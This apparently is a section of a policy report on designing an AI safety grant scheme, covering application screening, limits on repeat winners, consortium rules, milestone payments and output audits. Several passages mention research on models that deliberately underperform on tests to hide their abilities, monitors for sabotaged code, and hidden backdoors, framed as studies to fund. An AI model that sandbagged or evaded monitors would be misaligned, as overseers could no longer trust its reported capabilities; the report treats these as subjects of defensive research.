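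| First round | Applications | Applicants' working days | Hours to sift | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proposal | 800 | 12,000 | 1,600 | 7.5% |
| Two pages | 800 | 3,100 | 530 | 7.5% |
| Two pages | 1,600 | 4,700 | 1,070 | 3.8% |
| Two pages | 3,200 | 7,900 | 2,130 | 1.9% |

The short form saves applicants' time until there are about 5,250 of them, but the funder's saving ends at 2,400. The Alignment Project already shortlisted applicants before asking for full proposals, so how much a similar scheme would gain depends on the length of its first form.

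A two-page outline may be too short for reviewers to recognise an unusual idea. The outline should leave out general claims about the importance of AI safety and state what the team will build or prove, how it will measure the result, who will do the work and which other funders it has approached. The funder can test its initial screening by inviting 20 randomly chosen rejected teams to submit full proposals and paying them for their time. If two of the 20 proposals were good enough to win, about 70 of the 700 rejected teams might have produced a winning proposal, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

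### Which limits do the least harm

American agencies have used different limits for years, and GAO's figures allow a crude comparison.

| Agency | Limit per firm, March 2024 | Share of Phase II awards won by the 22 most frequent winners, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | One Phase I proposal per call | 0% |
| Education | None | 1% |
| Health and Human Services | None | 2% |
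| Agriculture | Two Phase I awards a year | 3% |
| NASA | Ten proposals and five Phase I SBIR awards per call | 10% |
| Energy | Ten proposals per Phase I call | 12% |
| Defense | None | 17% |
| Homeland Security | None | 26% |

Agencies with a tight limit have few repeat winners, but among agencies with no limit, the share of repeat winners ranges from 1% to 26%. The health and education departments mostly use open topics, which are less prone to lock-in than specified ones. Switching to open topics may therefore reduce repeat wins as much as a limit would.

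**Caps on proposals** give reviewers less to read and make applicants choose their best idea, but they hurt firms that need many attempts. Neal said that her clients usually have to submit seven or eight proposals to win one or two, a success rate of about 20%. At that rate, a firm limited to three proposals a year would have about an even chance of winning nothing. In AI safety, the limit should apply to lead researchers. A limit per university would force administrators, who know less about the subject than the funder's panel, to choose between a computer scientist and an economist. The example scheme could allow each person to lead one application and join one other.

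Caps on awards limit concentration directly, but they cut off a team when it may be most useful, such as one that maintains a testing tool other researchers depend on. A firm can also avoid a cap by setting up a new company, unless the rule covers affiliates and named staff.

**Reserved money for newcomers** adds entrants without excluding anyone. Ernst's bill would have set aside 2.5% of each agency's SBIR budget for $40,000 awards to first-time winners, with a two-page application, and her office expected about 2,700 new firms a year. Congress dropped the idea. The example scheme could reserve £3 million, enough for 37 pilot awards of £80,000. It should define a newcomer by the people on the team, so that an established laboratory can't qualify by forming a new company. To avoid funding weak projects, it should apply the main competition's minimum standard and return unspent money to that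 competition.

The American experience with requiring **a record of results** is discouraging. Since 2023, a firm with more than 50 Phase I awards in five years has had to win one Phase II award for every two Phase I awards. A firm with more than 50 Phase II awards in ten years has had to show at least $250,000 in sales and investment per award. Only six firms failed to meet these standards in the first year. Firms that fail are limited to 20 new awards a year from each agency, which is more than most of the six would have won anyway. GAO estimated that applying the first standard in earlier years would have moved about $27.5 million, or 0.6% of Phase I money.

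The standards may also change what firms propose. Five of the ten firms GAO interviewed said they could switch to less risky ideas, which are more likely to reach the second phase. An AI safety funder would do real damage by rewarding success this way, because it also needs negative results.

A team should get a second award only if it finished the first project and published what it found, including failures. From the third award onwards, the funder could also ask the team to name one person outside it who has used, tested or tried to refute its work. Reviewers should score the new proposal without names before they see this record. A strong record can then settle a close decision but can't make up for a weak idea.

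## Setting rules for research consortia

Several organisations can share one *consortium grant*, but limits on repeat winners usually apply to whoever leads the application. One member, the coordinator, deals with the funder, and the partners divide the project into *work packages*, each with its own tasks and budget.

The EU normally funds research through consortia. By January 2025, collaborative projects had received 81% of Horizon Europe's grant money and had 11.3 participants on average, according to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025). In Pillar II, which covers global challenges and industrial competitiveness, the average is 16, up from 12 in the previous programme.

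### The minimum-partner rule

A collaborative project in Horizon Europe must normally include at least three independent organisations from three different countries. At least one must be in an EU member state, and the others can be in countries that have joined the programme by agreement. In the 1990s, a consortium normally needed members from only two EU countries, preferably working at different stages of the chain from research to production (Breschi and Cusmano, 2004, *Unveiling the texture of a European Research Area*). The programme that starts in 2028 may change the rule again, so a funder that wants to copy the rule should check the final text.

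The EU hopes that consortium partners will share knowledge, use each other's data and equipment, and build ties across borders that outlast the project. The case for cross-border consortia is strongest where no single country has enough of what the research needs. For example, one country may have too few patients with a rare disease for a statistically reliable trial.

Most consortia are much larger than the rule requires, which leaves less money for each partner. The average Pillar II grant is €6.4 million, or about €400,000 each for 16 partners. If 16 partners shared one of the example scheme's £500,000 awards, each would get about £31,000, which pays for two months of one researcher's time.

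### Why partners do less than they promised

Suppose a partner could do a task that would add £600,000 to the value of the results its consortium shares, such as a tool that every member can use. Call this joint benefit B. The partner receives only a share of it, s, but bears the whole cost of the work. It therefore does the task only if:

**cost of effort < s × B**

If three partners benefit equally from a task worth £600,000 in total, each partner's share, s, is one third, and the task is worth £200,000 to the partner that does it. With twelve partners, it is worth £50,000 to that partner. If the task costs £80,000, the partner does it in the small group but skips it in the large one, although the twelve together would have gained £520,000 after the cost.

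A grant that pays the £80,000 may not solve this, because the partner may have another use for the money. A software company given £80,000 to build a test for AI agents can instead charge the project for an engineer who was already checking the company's own product, which saves it £80,000. If it builds the test, it gains s × B, so it still builds the test only if s × B is more than £80,000. It may not have to lie, because a loosely worded work package can cover both activities.

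The model also shows how much a consortium loses overall. Assume that many useful tasks each have the benefit B, and that their costs are spread evenly between nothing and B. The partners do a fraction s of these tasks, the cheapest ones, and each brings an average net gain of B × (1 − s/2). If they did every task, the average net gain would be B/2. They therefore achieve:

**Share of the possible gain = 2s − s²**

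Meetings, reports and the legal agreement between partners also take time, assumed in the last column of the table to be 15 working days per partner. At £200,000 a year per researcher, a £500,000 award pays for about 550 days of researcher time.

| Partners | Value of the £600,000 task to the partner that does it | Share of the possible gain | Share of the award's working days spent on coordination |
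|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £600,000 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | £200,000 | 56% | 8% |
| 6 | £100,000 | 31% | 16% |
| 12 | £50,000 | 16% | 33% |

Real consortia do better than the model predicts, because partners want the coordinator to invite them again and researchers often care about the result for its own sake. The model also assumes that the rest of the project survives if one partner skips its task. If a missing part would stop the whole project, then B for that part is the value of everything the consortium produces, and even a partner that gets a twelfth of the benefit has a good reason to finish. A funder should therefore prefer partners whose absence would stop the project.

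### Counting work that partners do anyway

The EU's partnerships with industry show what can happen when nobody checks whether work is new. In *co-programmed partnerships*, the European Commission and its partners agree on a research agenda, and the partners promise to support it with activities that the EU does not fund. In annexes to the interim evaluation, the Commission reports that partners had declared €10.1 billion of these activities by the end of 2023, about €3.20 for every euro of EU money. The activities are not formally certified, and the Commission says very little is known about them, including whether several partners declared the same one.

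The figure was about €0.55 per euro in the EU's more formal partnerships, most of which must have auditors certify such activities. But members of these partnerships also put far more money into the EU-funded projects themselves, so they needed to declare less elsewhere.

The co-programmed partnership for AI, data and robotics is the closest in subject to an AI safety scheme. The EU had put €607 million into its projects, and participants had added €54 million, about nine cents for each euro from the EU. Partners also declared €145 million worth of their own activities for 2021 and 2022. Some of that work may be valuable, but a company with an AI product would have done much of it without the partnership. A safety funder should count such activities as matching contributions only if the partner can show that the work is new.

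### Do the same organisations keep winning?

A minimum-partner rule can also protect established organisations, because a newcomer needs contacts at other organisations before it can apply. Breschi and Cusmano mapped 3,874 projects and 9,816 organisations that the EU funded between 1992 and 1996. They found that 68% of the organisations joined only one project, while a core of 674 had each worked with at least seven others in the core.

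The core also attracted most of the new links. Breschi and Cusmano counted each organisation's links early in the period, then looked at who gained links later. Organisations with fewer than ten links made up 87% of the network and received 44% of the new links. Those with 50 to 60 links made up 0.2% and received more than 4%, about 20 times their share of the network. Breschi and Cusmano concluded that the core had formed early and closed quickly. However, 91% of the ordinary partners that took part in exactly two projects had a different coordinator the second time.

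Those data cover only funded projects, so they can't show whether outsiders applied and lost or never applied. *Closed clubs* (Enger, 2018) covers both applications and funded projects for 2,216 universities and colleges in 27 countries. It measures how well connected each institution was in the previous EU programme, then tracks its applications to collaborative projects in the first two years of Horizon 2020. Well-connected institutions applied more often and won more projects, and the advantage was greater for those with more resources and stronger research. Almost half of the institutions did not apply. Part of the concentration therefore arises before reviewers read any proposals, and fairer scoring would not remove that part.

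In *Proposal success in Horizon 2020*, Wanzenböck, Lata and Ince compared 7,208 successful and rejected proposals and found that consortia with more experience, better reputations and a larger share of Western European partners were more likely to win funding.

Horizon Europe has many newcomers, but few of them lead projects. The interim evaluation found that 51% of participants had not taken part in Horizon 2020, and that they had received €4.2 billion of the €43.2 billion awarded. Only 4% of the universities that coordinated projects were new. EARTO, an association of European research institutes, reports that six of the ten largest recipients in Pillar II are its members.

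*Collaboration, Integration, and Thematic Exploration in European Framework Programmes* (Orsanigo, Louf and colleagues, 2026) covers all nine programmes since 1984. New countries start at the margin and gradually become better connected, but a gap between core and periphery remains. Regional figures somewhat exaggerate how concentrated projects are, because the regions with the most projects include those where national research institutes have their headquarters.

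### Capture or quality?

The established organisations may win because they are better. Breschi and Cusmano found that the core included leading technology companies and many outstanding public research bodies. Wanzenböck and colleagues argue that experience also helps, because partners who know each other have already built trust and working routines, and can divide tasks sensibly. In the effort model, a partner that expects to work with the same people again also has more to lose by doing a poor job.

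The argument that this is capture is that connections bring advantages unrelated to the research. Experienced institutions know how to write proposals, and newcomers have to compete for the attention of those institutions. Enger notes that earlier studies found EU funding was skewed but didn't settle whether the skew was unmerited. His own results don't settle it either, because reputation and research strength help an institution become well connected.

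None of these studies compared what insiders and newcomers went on to produce, which would be a better test of favouritism. If reviewers favour insiders, they will fund some whose proposals are weaker than those of the newcomers they reject. Among projects that only just won funding, insiders' work should then turn out worse than newcomers'. If the two do equally well, the insiders probably won on merit. A safety funder could run this comparison if it kept its scores and judged the results without seeing names, although it would need several rounds of awards to have enough cases.

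A safety funder has reason to worry about this concentration even if it reflects quality. Breschi, Cassi and colleagues (2009) found that the networks formed around the EU's information technology research helped generate and especially spread knowledge. They advised policymakers to help more European organisations become global hubs, but also to bring in more dynamic small firms, because a settled network can lock research into an unproductive direction. This risk is greater in AI safety because nobody yet knows which methods will work.

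### What collaboration adds

Some evidence suggests that consortia produce better research, but it is weak. The UK evaluation found higher citation counts for Horizon 2020 papers, though this may only be because researchers saved their best ideas for large grants. A fair test would compare consortia with single teams that had equally good ideas and the same amount of money.

In a survey for the interim evaluation, researchers described how they had changed unsuccessful proposals to win national or regional money. Of those who answered the question, 85% had reduced the number of partners. The Commission treats this as a sign of what EU funding adds, and national funders may refuse to pay foreign partners. But some of the lost partners may not have been necessary. The same survey found that 82% had narrowed the project's scope, so the smaller teams were also attempting less.

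It's also hard to tell how much partners learn from each other. Breschi and Cusmano found that the average organisation in their network had about 22 links if all the partners in a project worked together, but only 4.5 if each partner dealt only with the coordinator. They considered both assumptions reasonable. A funder of a twelve-partner project may therefore think it is paying for 66 working relationships and get only 11.

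Industrial partners raise a similar question, because a company can appear on a proposal without doing much of the research. Companies put about €0.50 of their own money into Horizon Europe projects for each euro they received, while universities added €0.03. That shows some commitment, but part of the difference comes from the rules, because the EU covers a smaller share of the costs in some kinds of project that attract companies. The amount also doesn't show whether the company's work was essential. A hospital software firm that supplies records of AI errors may matter more to a safety project than a company that spends ten times as much on its own work package.

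### What consortia could do for AI safety

The best reason to form an AI safety consortium is to connect independent researchers with organisations that have access to the most capable models. A university group may have a promising method for detecting deception but no way to test it on a leading developer's model with the usual safeguards removed. The developer could run the test itself, but outsiders would have less reason to trust the result.

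Some experiments also need separate teams. To find out whether inspectors can spot a model that deliberately does badly on tests, one team has to train such a model and another has to look for the fault without knowing where it is. ARIA's cybersecurity call similarly separates builders from attackers.

A consortium can also bring together models or data that no single organisation holds. Three developers could let the same university team try one monitoring method on all their models, to learn whether it works on models other than the one its inventors used. Banks or hospitals could pool records of AI failures that are too rare for any one of them to study.

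In a research consortium, a successful experiment can harm the developer. Suppose a test is worth £200,000 to the developer as its share of the joint benefit, but has a good chance of revealing a fault and delaying a product, at an expected cost of £250,000. The developer is better off if the test never happens, even if the grant pays for everything. It can obstruct the test without openly refusing, for example by taking four months to approve an account or by providing an older model. The funder should therefore secure the developer's cooperation before the experiment begins.

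### Rules for the example scheme

The example scheme should set no minimum number of partners. A team could apply alone, and a group would state which part of the project would stop without each member. Reviewers would remove any partner that failed this test, along with its budget. If each partner adds 15 days of coordination to an award, as assumed earlier, 60 awards with twelve partners each would need 8,100 more days of coordination than 60 awards with three. That is about a quarter of all the research time the scheme can buy, worth £7.4 million.

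The main objection is that without a minimum, established teams may never look beyond their usual colleagues. EU incentives to include countries with low participation seem to have had some effect, since the share of collaborative projects with a partner from one of those countries rose from 47% in Horizon 2020 to 58% in Horizon Europe. A safety funder can get some of this benefit without forcing anyone to find partners before applying. Under the EU's Hop-on Facility, research institutions from these countries can join projects already running, and 140 had won a place by January 2025. Some institutions complained that they struggled to find a project that would take them, for lack of contacts. The example scheme could set aside £1 million to add a newcomer to each of 20 projects, at £50,000 each, and make the introductions itself.

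Each task should be separable and have one named owner. "Dr Okafor will publish 200 recorded cases of agents hiding errors by March" is better than "Partners 3 to 7 will study agent reliability", which makes nobody responsible. With a named owner, everyone knows whom to ask, and Dr Okafor gets the credit. In the model, this raises s for that task from a twelfth towards 1. Partners easily neglect the joint task of combining their results, so the coordinator should own it and have a budget for it. Before the project starts, partners should also list related work they have already planned, so that they cannot charge it to the grant later.

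The coordinator needs the right to move money away from a partner that does not deliver. The company in the earlier example could either build the £80,000 test, which is worth £50,000 to it in a group of twelve, or charge the project for existing work. If the chance that the coordinator notices and takes the money back is q, charging for existing work is worth £80,000 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than £50,000 once q is above 37.5%. The coordinator must therefore be willing to act on a good share of cases, though not all of them. Many coordinators will be reluctant, because they may need the same partner next year.

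Coordinators could also use this power to enrich their own laboratories, so they should need the funder's consent to move money to their own organisation, and a partner should have two weeks to appeal. The rule is easiest to apply when the funder pays a lump sum for each finished task, because there are no time sheets to dispute.

When a project depends on a company's model, the grant agreement should specify the access. "The company will support the research" is not enough. The agreement should state:

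- which model and version the researchers will use, and whether they can retrain it or switch off its safeguards
- the date on which access starts, how long it lasts and how much computing the company will provide
- who can suspend access, for what reasons and how quickly the company must explain a suspension
- what happens if access ends early, including which other model the team will use.

The funder should release most of the money only after the researchers have logged in to the company's model and run a small test. A company that supplies only access needs no grant, and not giving it one avoids most of the deadweight, meaning public money spent on work that would have happened anyway. The company also should not coordinate the project, because it would then control the budget of the people testing its model.

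A £500,000 project on models that deliberately do badly on tests could follow all these rules with three members. A nonprofit receives £170,000 to retrain copies of a company's model so that some hide their abilities. A university receives £250,000 to identify those copies and coordinate the project. The company provides the model and computing but receives no money. The remaining £80,000 is reserved for switching to an openly available model if the company withdraws. The nonprofit keeps secret which copies hide their abilities until the university has submitted its answers, and each team publishes its own part whatever the result.

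## Milestones and payment rules

A funder can pay for what a team spends, the work it completes or the results it gets. Paying consortium partners a fixed sum for each finished task avoids arguments over time sheets, but it also changes the partners' incentives. Funders usually tie some of the money to *milestones*, which are results or events both sides agree on in advance.

### Three ways to pay

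Under *cost reimbursement*, the recipient reports its spending and the funder reimburses it, up to a limit. The recipient loses little if an experiment fails or takes longer than planned. It also gains little by finishing early, and it can charge the grant for someone who mostly works on something else. Checking receipts does not reliably prevent this. The European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 02/2026* (2026) reports measurable errors in 26 of the 99 research payments examined, mostly in staff costs.

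A *lump-sum grant* fixes the amount before work starts, and the funder pays it when the recipient completes the agreed work. A team that does the work for less keeps the difference, so teams have a reason to overstate their costs when they apply, and later to do the minimum the funder will accept on each task.

Under *payment for results*, as with a prize, the funder pays only if the team achieves an agreed outcome, such as building a monitoring tool that catches 90% of sabotaged code. The team bears the whole risk of failure, and the funder sees the outcome but not how the team reached it.

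| Method | What the recipient gains by doing | What the recipient can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Cost reimbursement | Spending the whole budget and documenting it | Staff who work on something else, or slow and pointless work |
| Lump sum | Finishing the plan for less than the agreed amount | A padded budget, thin work, or a plan that no longer makes sense |
| Payment for results | Reaching the outcome by any means | Failed attempts, or a result it already had |

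### Why paying for a score can make the research worse

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why strong rewards can backfire. Their *multitask* argument runs as follows:

1. A job has several parts, and the employer can measure some of them much better than others.
2. The parts compete for the same working hours.
3. If pay depends on the measured part, workers earn more by moving hours to it.
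4. The stronger the reward, the more hours they move, until the unmeasured part gets little attention or none.
5. Most people do some good work even on a fixed wage, because they care about it or about their reputation. An employer who needs both parts may therefore do best to pay a fixed sum and reward neither.

Suppose a nonprofit wants to train a model to admit its mistakes. It can tune the model to score higher on a public test, or check whether the model admits mistakes in situations the test leaves out. The grant pays £10,000 for each extra point on the test. At first a day of tuning adds 0.1 points, which earns £1,000, and later days add less. A day of checking earns nothing and may show that the score is misleading. If the researchers value a day of checking at £300, they will keep tuning until a day adds less than 0.03 points. By then they may have used up the grant. Paying only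 for gains at equal capability would stop them from switching to a larger model to raise the score, but not from tuning.

The argument depends on the two parts competing. If checking also turns up training examples that raise the score, paying for the score encourages checking too. The cost of measuring the neglected part also matters. A funder that can hire outsiders to test the model in new situations can reward both parts.

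Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the others in a second job with fixed pay. In a safety grant, one team could build a monitoring tool and earn a bonus for its performance, while a separate team on a fixed sum looks for ways the tool fails.

### How teams game milestones

The simplest trick is to promise work that is already finished. Li found that applicants to NIH often propose research that is nearly complete. From 2012, the government's Troubled Families programme paid English councils a fee for each family whose problems, such as truancy and crime, improved by a set amount. Councils claimed success with almost all of about 118,000 families, and some found cases by searching their records for families who had already improved. The official evaluation in 2016 found no consistent evidence that the programme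 had made a difference.

Results that arrive well ahead of schedule, or data files and code dated before the award, can be signs that a grantee is passing off earlier work as new. The funder can ask applicants to hand over whatever they already have on the question and pay only for what they add.

Teams can also set targets they are sure to hit, much as some frequent SBIR winners told GAO they could switch to safer ideas. If nearly every team in a programme succeeds, the targets may be too easy. A funder can check for this before signing by asking three outside researchers to predict the outcome of each milestone. If all three are 95% sure of the same outcome, the funder will learn almost nothing by paying for the work.

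Grantees paid by milestone can collect more payments by splitting one result into several. In the 1990s, Australia began basing part of its university funding on the number of papers published. Linda Butler, who studies publication data, found that output then grew most in journals with low citation impact, though other researchers have since disputed her account of the policy's effects. Split milestones usually share the same data, method and conclusion. Reviewers can ask whether each one would still be worth paying for if the others failed.

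Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between answers from two unnamed models, is a good example of AI companies tuning to the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before it released Llama 4, and that the site's rules let companies withhold scores they did not like. Even if all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would put the highest score about two standard errors above the true level.

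A model tuned to one test does worse on new questions, so the funder can ask an outside team to write a second test and keep it secret. Live attackers are even harder to tune for. ARIA cites a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which software with machine-checked proofs withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

### What happened when the EU moved to lump sums

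The EU began testing lump sums for research in 2018 and intends to award at least half of Horizon Europe's budget this way by the end of the programme. Under the European Commission's *How to manage your lump sum grants* (2026), applicants usually estimate their costs in detail, reviewers check the estimates, and the agreement fixes an amount for each work package. Nobody checks the actual costs afterwards. In Horizon Europe, officials judge a work package by the activities the team carried out, whatever the results, so a team that runs a sound experiment and finds nothing still gets the full amount.

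A team that gives up on a hopeless method can receive less money than one that carries out every remaining step of the plan. If the first team finds no alternative, it can declare the package partly complete at the end of the project and receive a matching share, while the second can receive the full amount. The first team can avoid this loss by amending the agreement to substitute equivalent work, but only before officials assess its report.

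The Commission estimates from surveys that lump sums cut recipients' administrative costs by 14% to 30%, mainly by ending financial reports. Recipients of ordinary grants said each partner spent a median of six days on financial reporting in every reporting period, and recipients who had tried both kinds said lump sums saved them eight days. The total saving is only 1.6% to 2.1% of the grant money, because administration is a small part of a project's cost. For the example scheme, that would be £480,000 to £630,000, or about one average award.

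Applicants lose some of this saving because they have to fill in a detailed budget table. About half of the respondents to a survey by Genschel, Chicoș and colleagues (*Assessment of Lump Sum Funding in Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe*, 2024) said this took no significant time, and the rest reported a median of five days. If half of the example scheme's 800 applicants spent five days each at £400 a day, the tables would cost £800,000, more than the scheme would save. If only the 100 shortlisted applicants filled them in, the cost would fall to £100,000.

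It is less clear whether anyone checks the content of the work. Genschel and colleagues, who work for the Commission, found that it had paid 499 of 520 completed lump-sum grants in full. In 13 of the other 21, the recipients reported unfinished work. Project officers cut only eight grants below what the recipients had claimed, by a median of 11%. Genschel and colleagues conclude that the checks work as intended, but the figures would be the same if officers rarely looked closely. Only a thorough check of a random sample could show which explanation is right. The Commission began in-depth technical reviews at the end of 2024, after these grants had closed. Reviewers examine one participant's records, such as laboratory notebooks, and can interview researchers or visit them.

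Padded budgets are just as hard to rule out. Reviewers' comments led to cuts in 24 of 245 grants, and the average cut across all the grants was 0.2%. Most reviewers were confident in their assessment of the costs, but only 43% thought the process was well designed to prevent inflated sums. Recipients don't have to keep financial records for the grant, so nobody can compare the budget with the real cost afterwards.

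The European Court of Auditors has asked for safeguards against paying for equipment that recipients budget for but never buy. It also notes that early-stage research is hard to link to milestones, and that the Commission has not fully carried out the Court's 2022 recommendation to define work packages more clearly. In 2023 the Commission was considering a size limit for lump-sum grants at the auditors' suggestion, according to Research Professional News' *This week*. Grant size is no obstacle for the example scheme, since 88% of the EU's lump-sum grants were below €3 million.

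In AI safety grants, computing is the item most likely to cause overpayment. A team might budget £100,000 for experiments and need only £50,000 because prices have halved. The example scheme should therefore reimburse computing at cost and pay a lump sum for people's work, because a cloud provider's bill is much easier to check than a time sheet.

### Stopping early or waiting longer

ARPA-E, the US energy agency modelled on DARPA, manages its projects far more closely than the EU does. It reviews each team's milestones and work plan every quarter, according to ExecutiveGov. Physics Today reports that a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes how managers can also shrink a project or give it more time and money. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) lists active management among three features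 that help the agency do its job.

Whether close management produces better research is harder to show. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, compared 25 firms that won awards in 2010 with rejected applicants and other clean-energy start-ups. The winners patented more than any comparison group. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but no better than other clean-energy start-ups. An agency spokesperson objected that the study left out firms that grew from university research the agency had funded. The bigger problem for grant design is that the agency picked the winners and gave them both money and close management, so the study can't isolate what the managers added.

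Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso's study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports patient funding instead. It followed 73 scientists, whom the institute began to fund between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. According to MIT News, it compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects. The institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the prize winners, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also took up new subjects more often, judging by the keywords on their papers. The institute winds down its support gradually, while ordinary NIH grants stop at once if the agency does not renew them.

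These findings conflict less than they seem to. The institute chose people with outstanding records and let them look for a subject, whereas ARPA-E funds defined technical projects, where one failed test can show that the idea won't work. Most AI safety experiments are closer to ARPA-E's projects. But researchers who expect to lose their funding after one bad result will avoid ideas that might produce one, so the funder needs a way to stop a project without punishing the team.

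### How ARIA dropped a stage

The £18 million machine-learning grant that ARIA cancelled was meant to be the second of two phases. For the first phase, ARIA (2025) asked for a technical roadmap and a plan for the organisation that would do the work.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director, David Dalrymple, explains that he had come to expect no applicant to succeed. Each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he had predicted, and he now thought many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. It hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

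This was a judgement about deadweight, and splitting the work into phases let ARIA act on it before committing the £18 million. The first phase tested the wrong thing, however. A good roadmap could show that a team was competent, but ARIA stopped for a reason outside any team's control. **At each decision point, a funder should therefore check whether the field still needs the work, as well as whether the team has done it well.** ARIA could also have saved applicants some wasted effort by treating stopping as an option from the start.

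By May 2026 ARIA had moved the £18 million into software tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs and left part of its applications budget unallocated. It also published questions it expects to revisit, including whether to open another call in 2027. ARIA renumbered the parts of the programme too, which could confuse a later evaluator, because "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in 2025 and now means applications. A funder that changes course should keep a dated list of its changes.

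### Paying for answers in the example scheme

The grant agreement should state each milestone as a question, together with the test that would answer it. One milestone might be "Does a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catch more sabotage than one that reads only its code, when both raise false alarms on 1% of honest code?" The agreement should also fix the models and the number of trials, and require the team to put equal effort into tuning both monitors. The funder should pay in full whether the answer is yes or no, as long as the team ran the agreed test properly. It should also pay for an unclear answer if the team followed the plan and publishes its data. A milestone such as "Build a monitor that catches 90% of sabotaged code" would reward only success.

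At £200,000 a year per researcher, a £500,000 award pays two people for 15 months. The example scheme could pay £200,000 at the start and £100,000 when the team answers its first question, in month six. It would hold back the last £200,000, or 40%, until two outside reviewers with no ties to the team have judged three things:

- whether the team's answer is sound
- whether the remaining work would still teach anyone something
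- whether somebody else is now likely to do it.

The funder should decide by the end of month eight, because the first £300,000 runs out a month later.

Holding back 40% of every award keeps £12 million in reserve. If the funder stops 15 of the 60 projects, it frees £3 million. Each stopped team should receive £50,000, enough to pay two researchers for about six weeks while they publish their results and look for other work. That costs £750,000. Reviews, at five hours each and £75 an hour, cost another £45,000. This leaves about £2.2 million, enough for four more awards.

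Reviewers will sometimes stop the wrong projects. Suppose that a pound left in a weak project produces 30% as much useful research as a pound in a new award, while a pound left in a sound project produces 150%, because the team has already hired people and built its tools. Only 73.5% of the £3 million survives the costs of stopping. If e is the share of stopped projects that were in fact sound, stopping is worthwhile when:

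**0.3 × (1 − e) + 1.5 × e < 0.735**

This holds while e is below about 36%. Reviewers often disagree about borderline proposals, so they should stop only the clear cases. Stopping a quarter of projects is a planning assumption and should never become a quota, which would force reviewers to stop sound projects in a good year.

Teams may hide bad news if it threatens the last payment. The gain from hiding a negative answer is:

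**H = (p₁ − p₂) × L**

Suppose a funder holds back £200,000 of a grant, and a team has a 95% chance of continuing after a positive answer and a 60% chance after a negative one. The team then gains £70,000 on average by disguising a negative answer as a positive one. The funder can shrink that gain by letting a team with a negative answer propose a new question for the remaining money. If this raises the team's chance of continuing after a negative answer to 85%, the gain falls to £20,000.

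The review should also be short enough that good teams don't leave to avoid it. Many of the strongest firms in SBIR left before the second stage for this reason, and the larger awards made at that stage then had little measurable effect. Teams could submit their answer, their data and two pages on what they would do next. If the scheme uses £80,000 pilots, the competition for the £1 million awards already serves as the first decision point.

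The funder could offer the freed £2.2 million to applicants who narrowly missed an award. It should choose among them by lottery, because picking the strongest teams would remove them from the comparison group and make the grants look more effective than they were.

Some projects will need new milestones before month six. A developer might retire the model that a team is studying, or release one that already does what the team planned to build. Either side should be able to submit a one-page request for a change and get a decision within two weeks. The new milestone must concern the same safety property and cost no more than the old one, and an outside reviewer should confirm that it isn't easier. Milestones that the funder has already paid for stay as they are.

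## Auditing what was produced

Milestone reviews help a funder decide whether to keep paying a team, but after the last payment the funder still needs to know what it bought. A *financial audit* checks whether the team spent the money as it claimed. An *output audit* checks whether the team did the work, whether the work is sound and whether it concerns safety. A project can pass one audit and fail the other, as these invented cases show.

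| Project | Financial audit | Output audit |
|---|---|---|
| A sound study of hidden backdoors, with one researcher's daily rate miscalculated | Fails | Passes |
| A customer-service feature described as safety research, with perfect time sheets | Passes | Fails |
| A monitoring tool whose reported scores nobody can reproduce | Passes | Fails |
| A careful experiment showing that a promising method doesn't work | Passes | Passes |

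### What the EU's auditors can detect

Each year the European Court of Auditors checks a random sample of EU payments and estimates the share of money spent against the rules. For the part of the budget that is mostly research, the rate was 3.3% in 2023 and 3.2% in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure*. The court treats anything above 2% as serious. The rate for the whole budget was slightly higher, at 3.6% in 2024 and 3.8% in 2025 (Apelblat (2026), in *The devil in the details*).

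Errors are common but mostly small. About a quarter of the research payments in the 2024 sample contained an error. If research is typical of its part of the budget, the average faulty payment was wrong by about an eighth. Simpler cost-reporting rules have not reduced errors much so far. Ufuk Avrupa (2025), a Turkish information service on EU research funding, reports that the auditors compared 65 Horizon 2020 projects with 34 from Horizon Europe, which has easier cost reporting, and found no significant difference in errors.

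A 3.2% error rate would cost the example scheme £960,000. If relabelling were as common as Chen and colleagues estimated among Chinese firms, it would cost £7.3 million. A financial audit would find almost none of it, because a company that pays engineers to build a product feature has genuine payslips to show. The court explains in a press release on Presseportal that the error rate does not measure fraud, inefficiency or waste.

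Financial auditors have even less to check when a funder pays for milestones instead of costs. The EU's pandemic recovery fund pays governments this way, and Apelblat reports that the European Court of Auditors found that it had paid for targets governments had not properly met, and that some targets had changed without explanation. Tony Murphy, the court's president, warned that adjusting targets to fit actual progress means paying the same amount for less. The example scheme pays lump sums for people's work, so its financial audit would cover little more than computing bills. Its output auditors should compare the results with the plan the team first signed and ask why each later change was made.

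### Why counting papers no longer works

Counting papers is much cheaper than auditing output, but AI can now write papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 contains 1,665 papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* had predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The total exceeded that range even with the rules in place. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

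The STOC organisers explain that AI tools make it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or why it matters. Such a paper can still be correct and useful, but a funder that paid two researchers for 15 months should know if an AI system did the work in a week.

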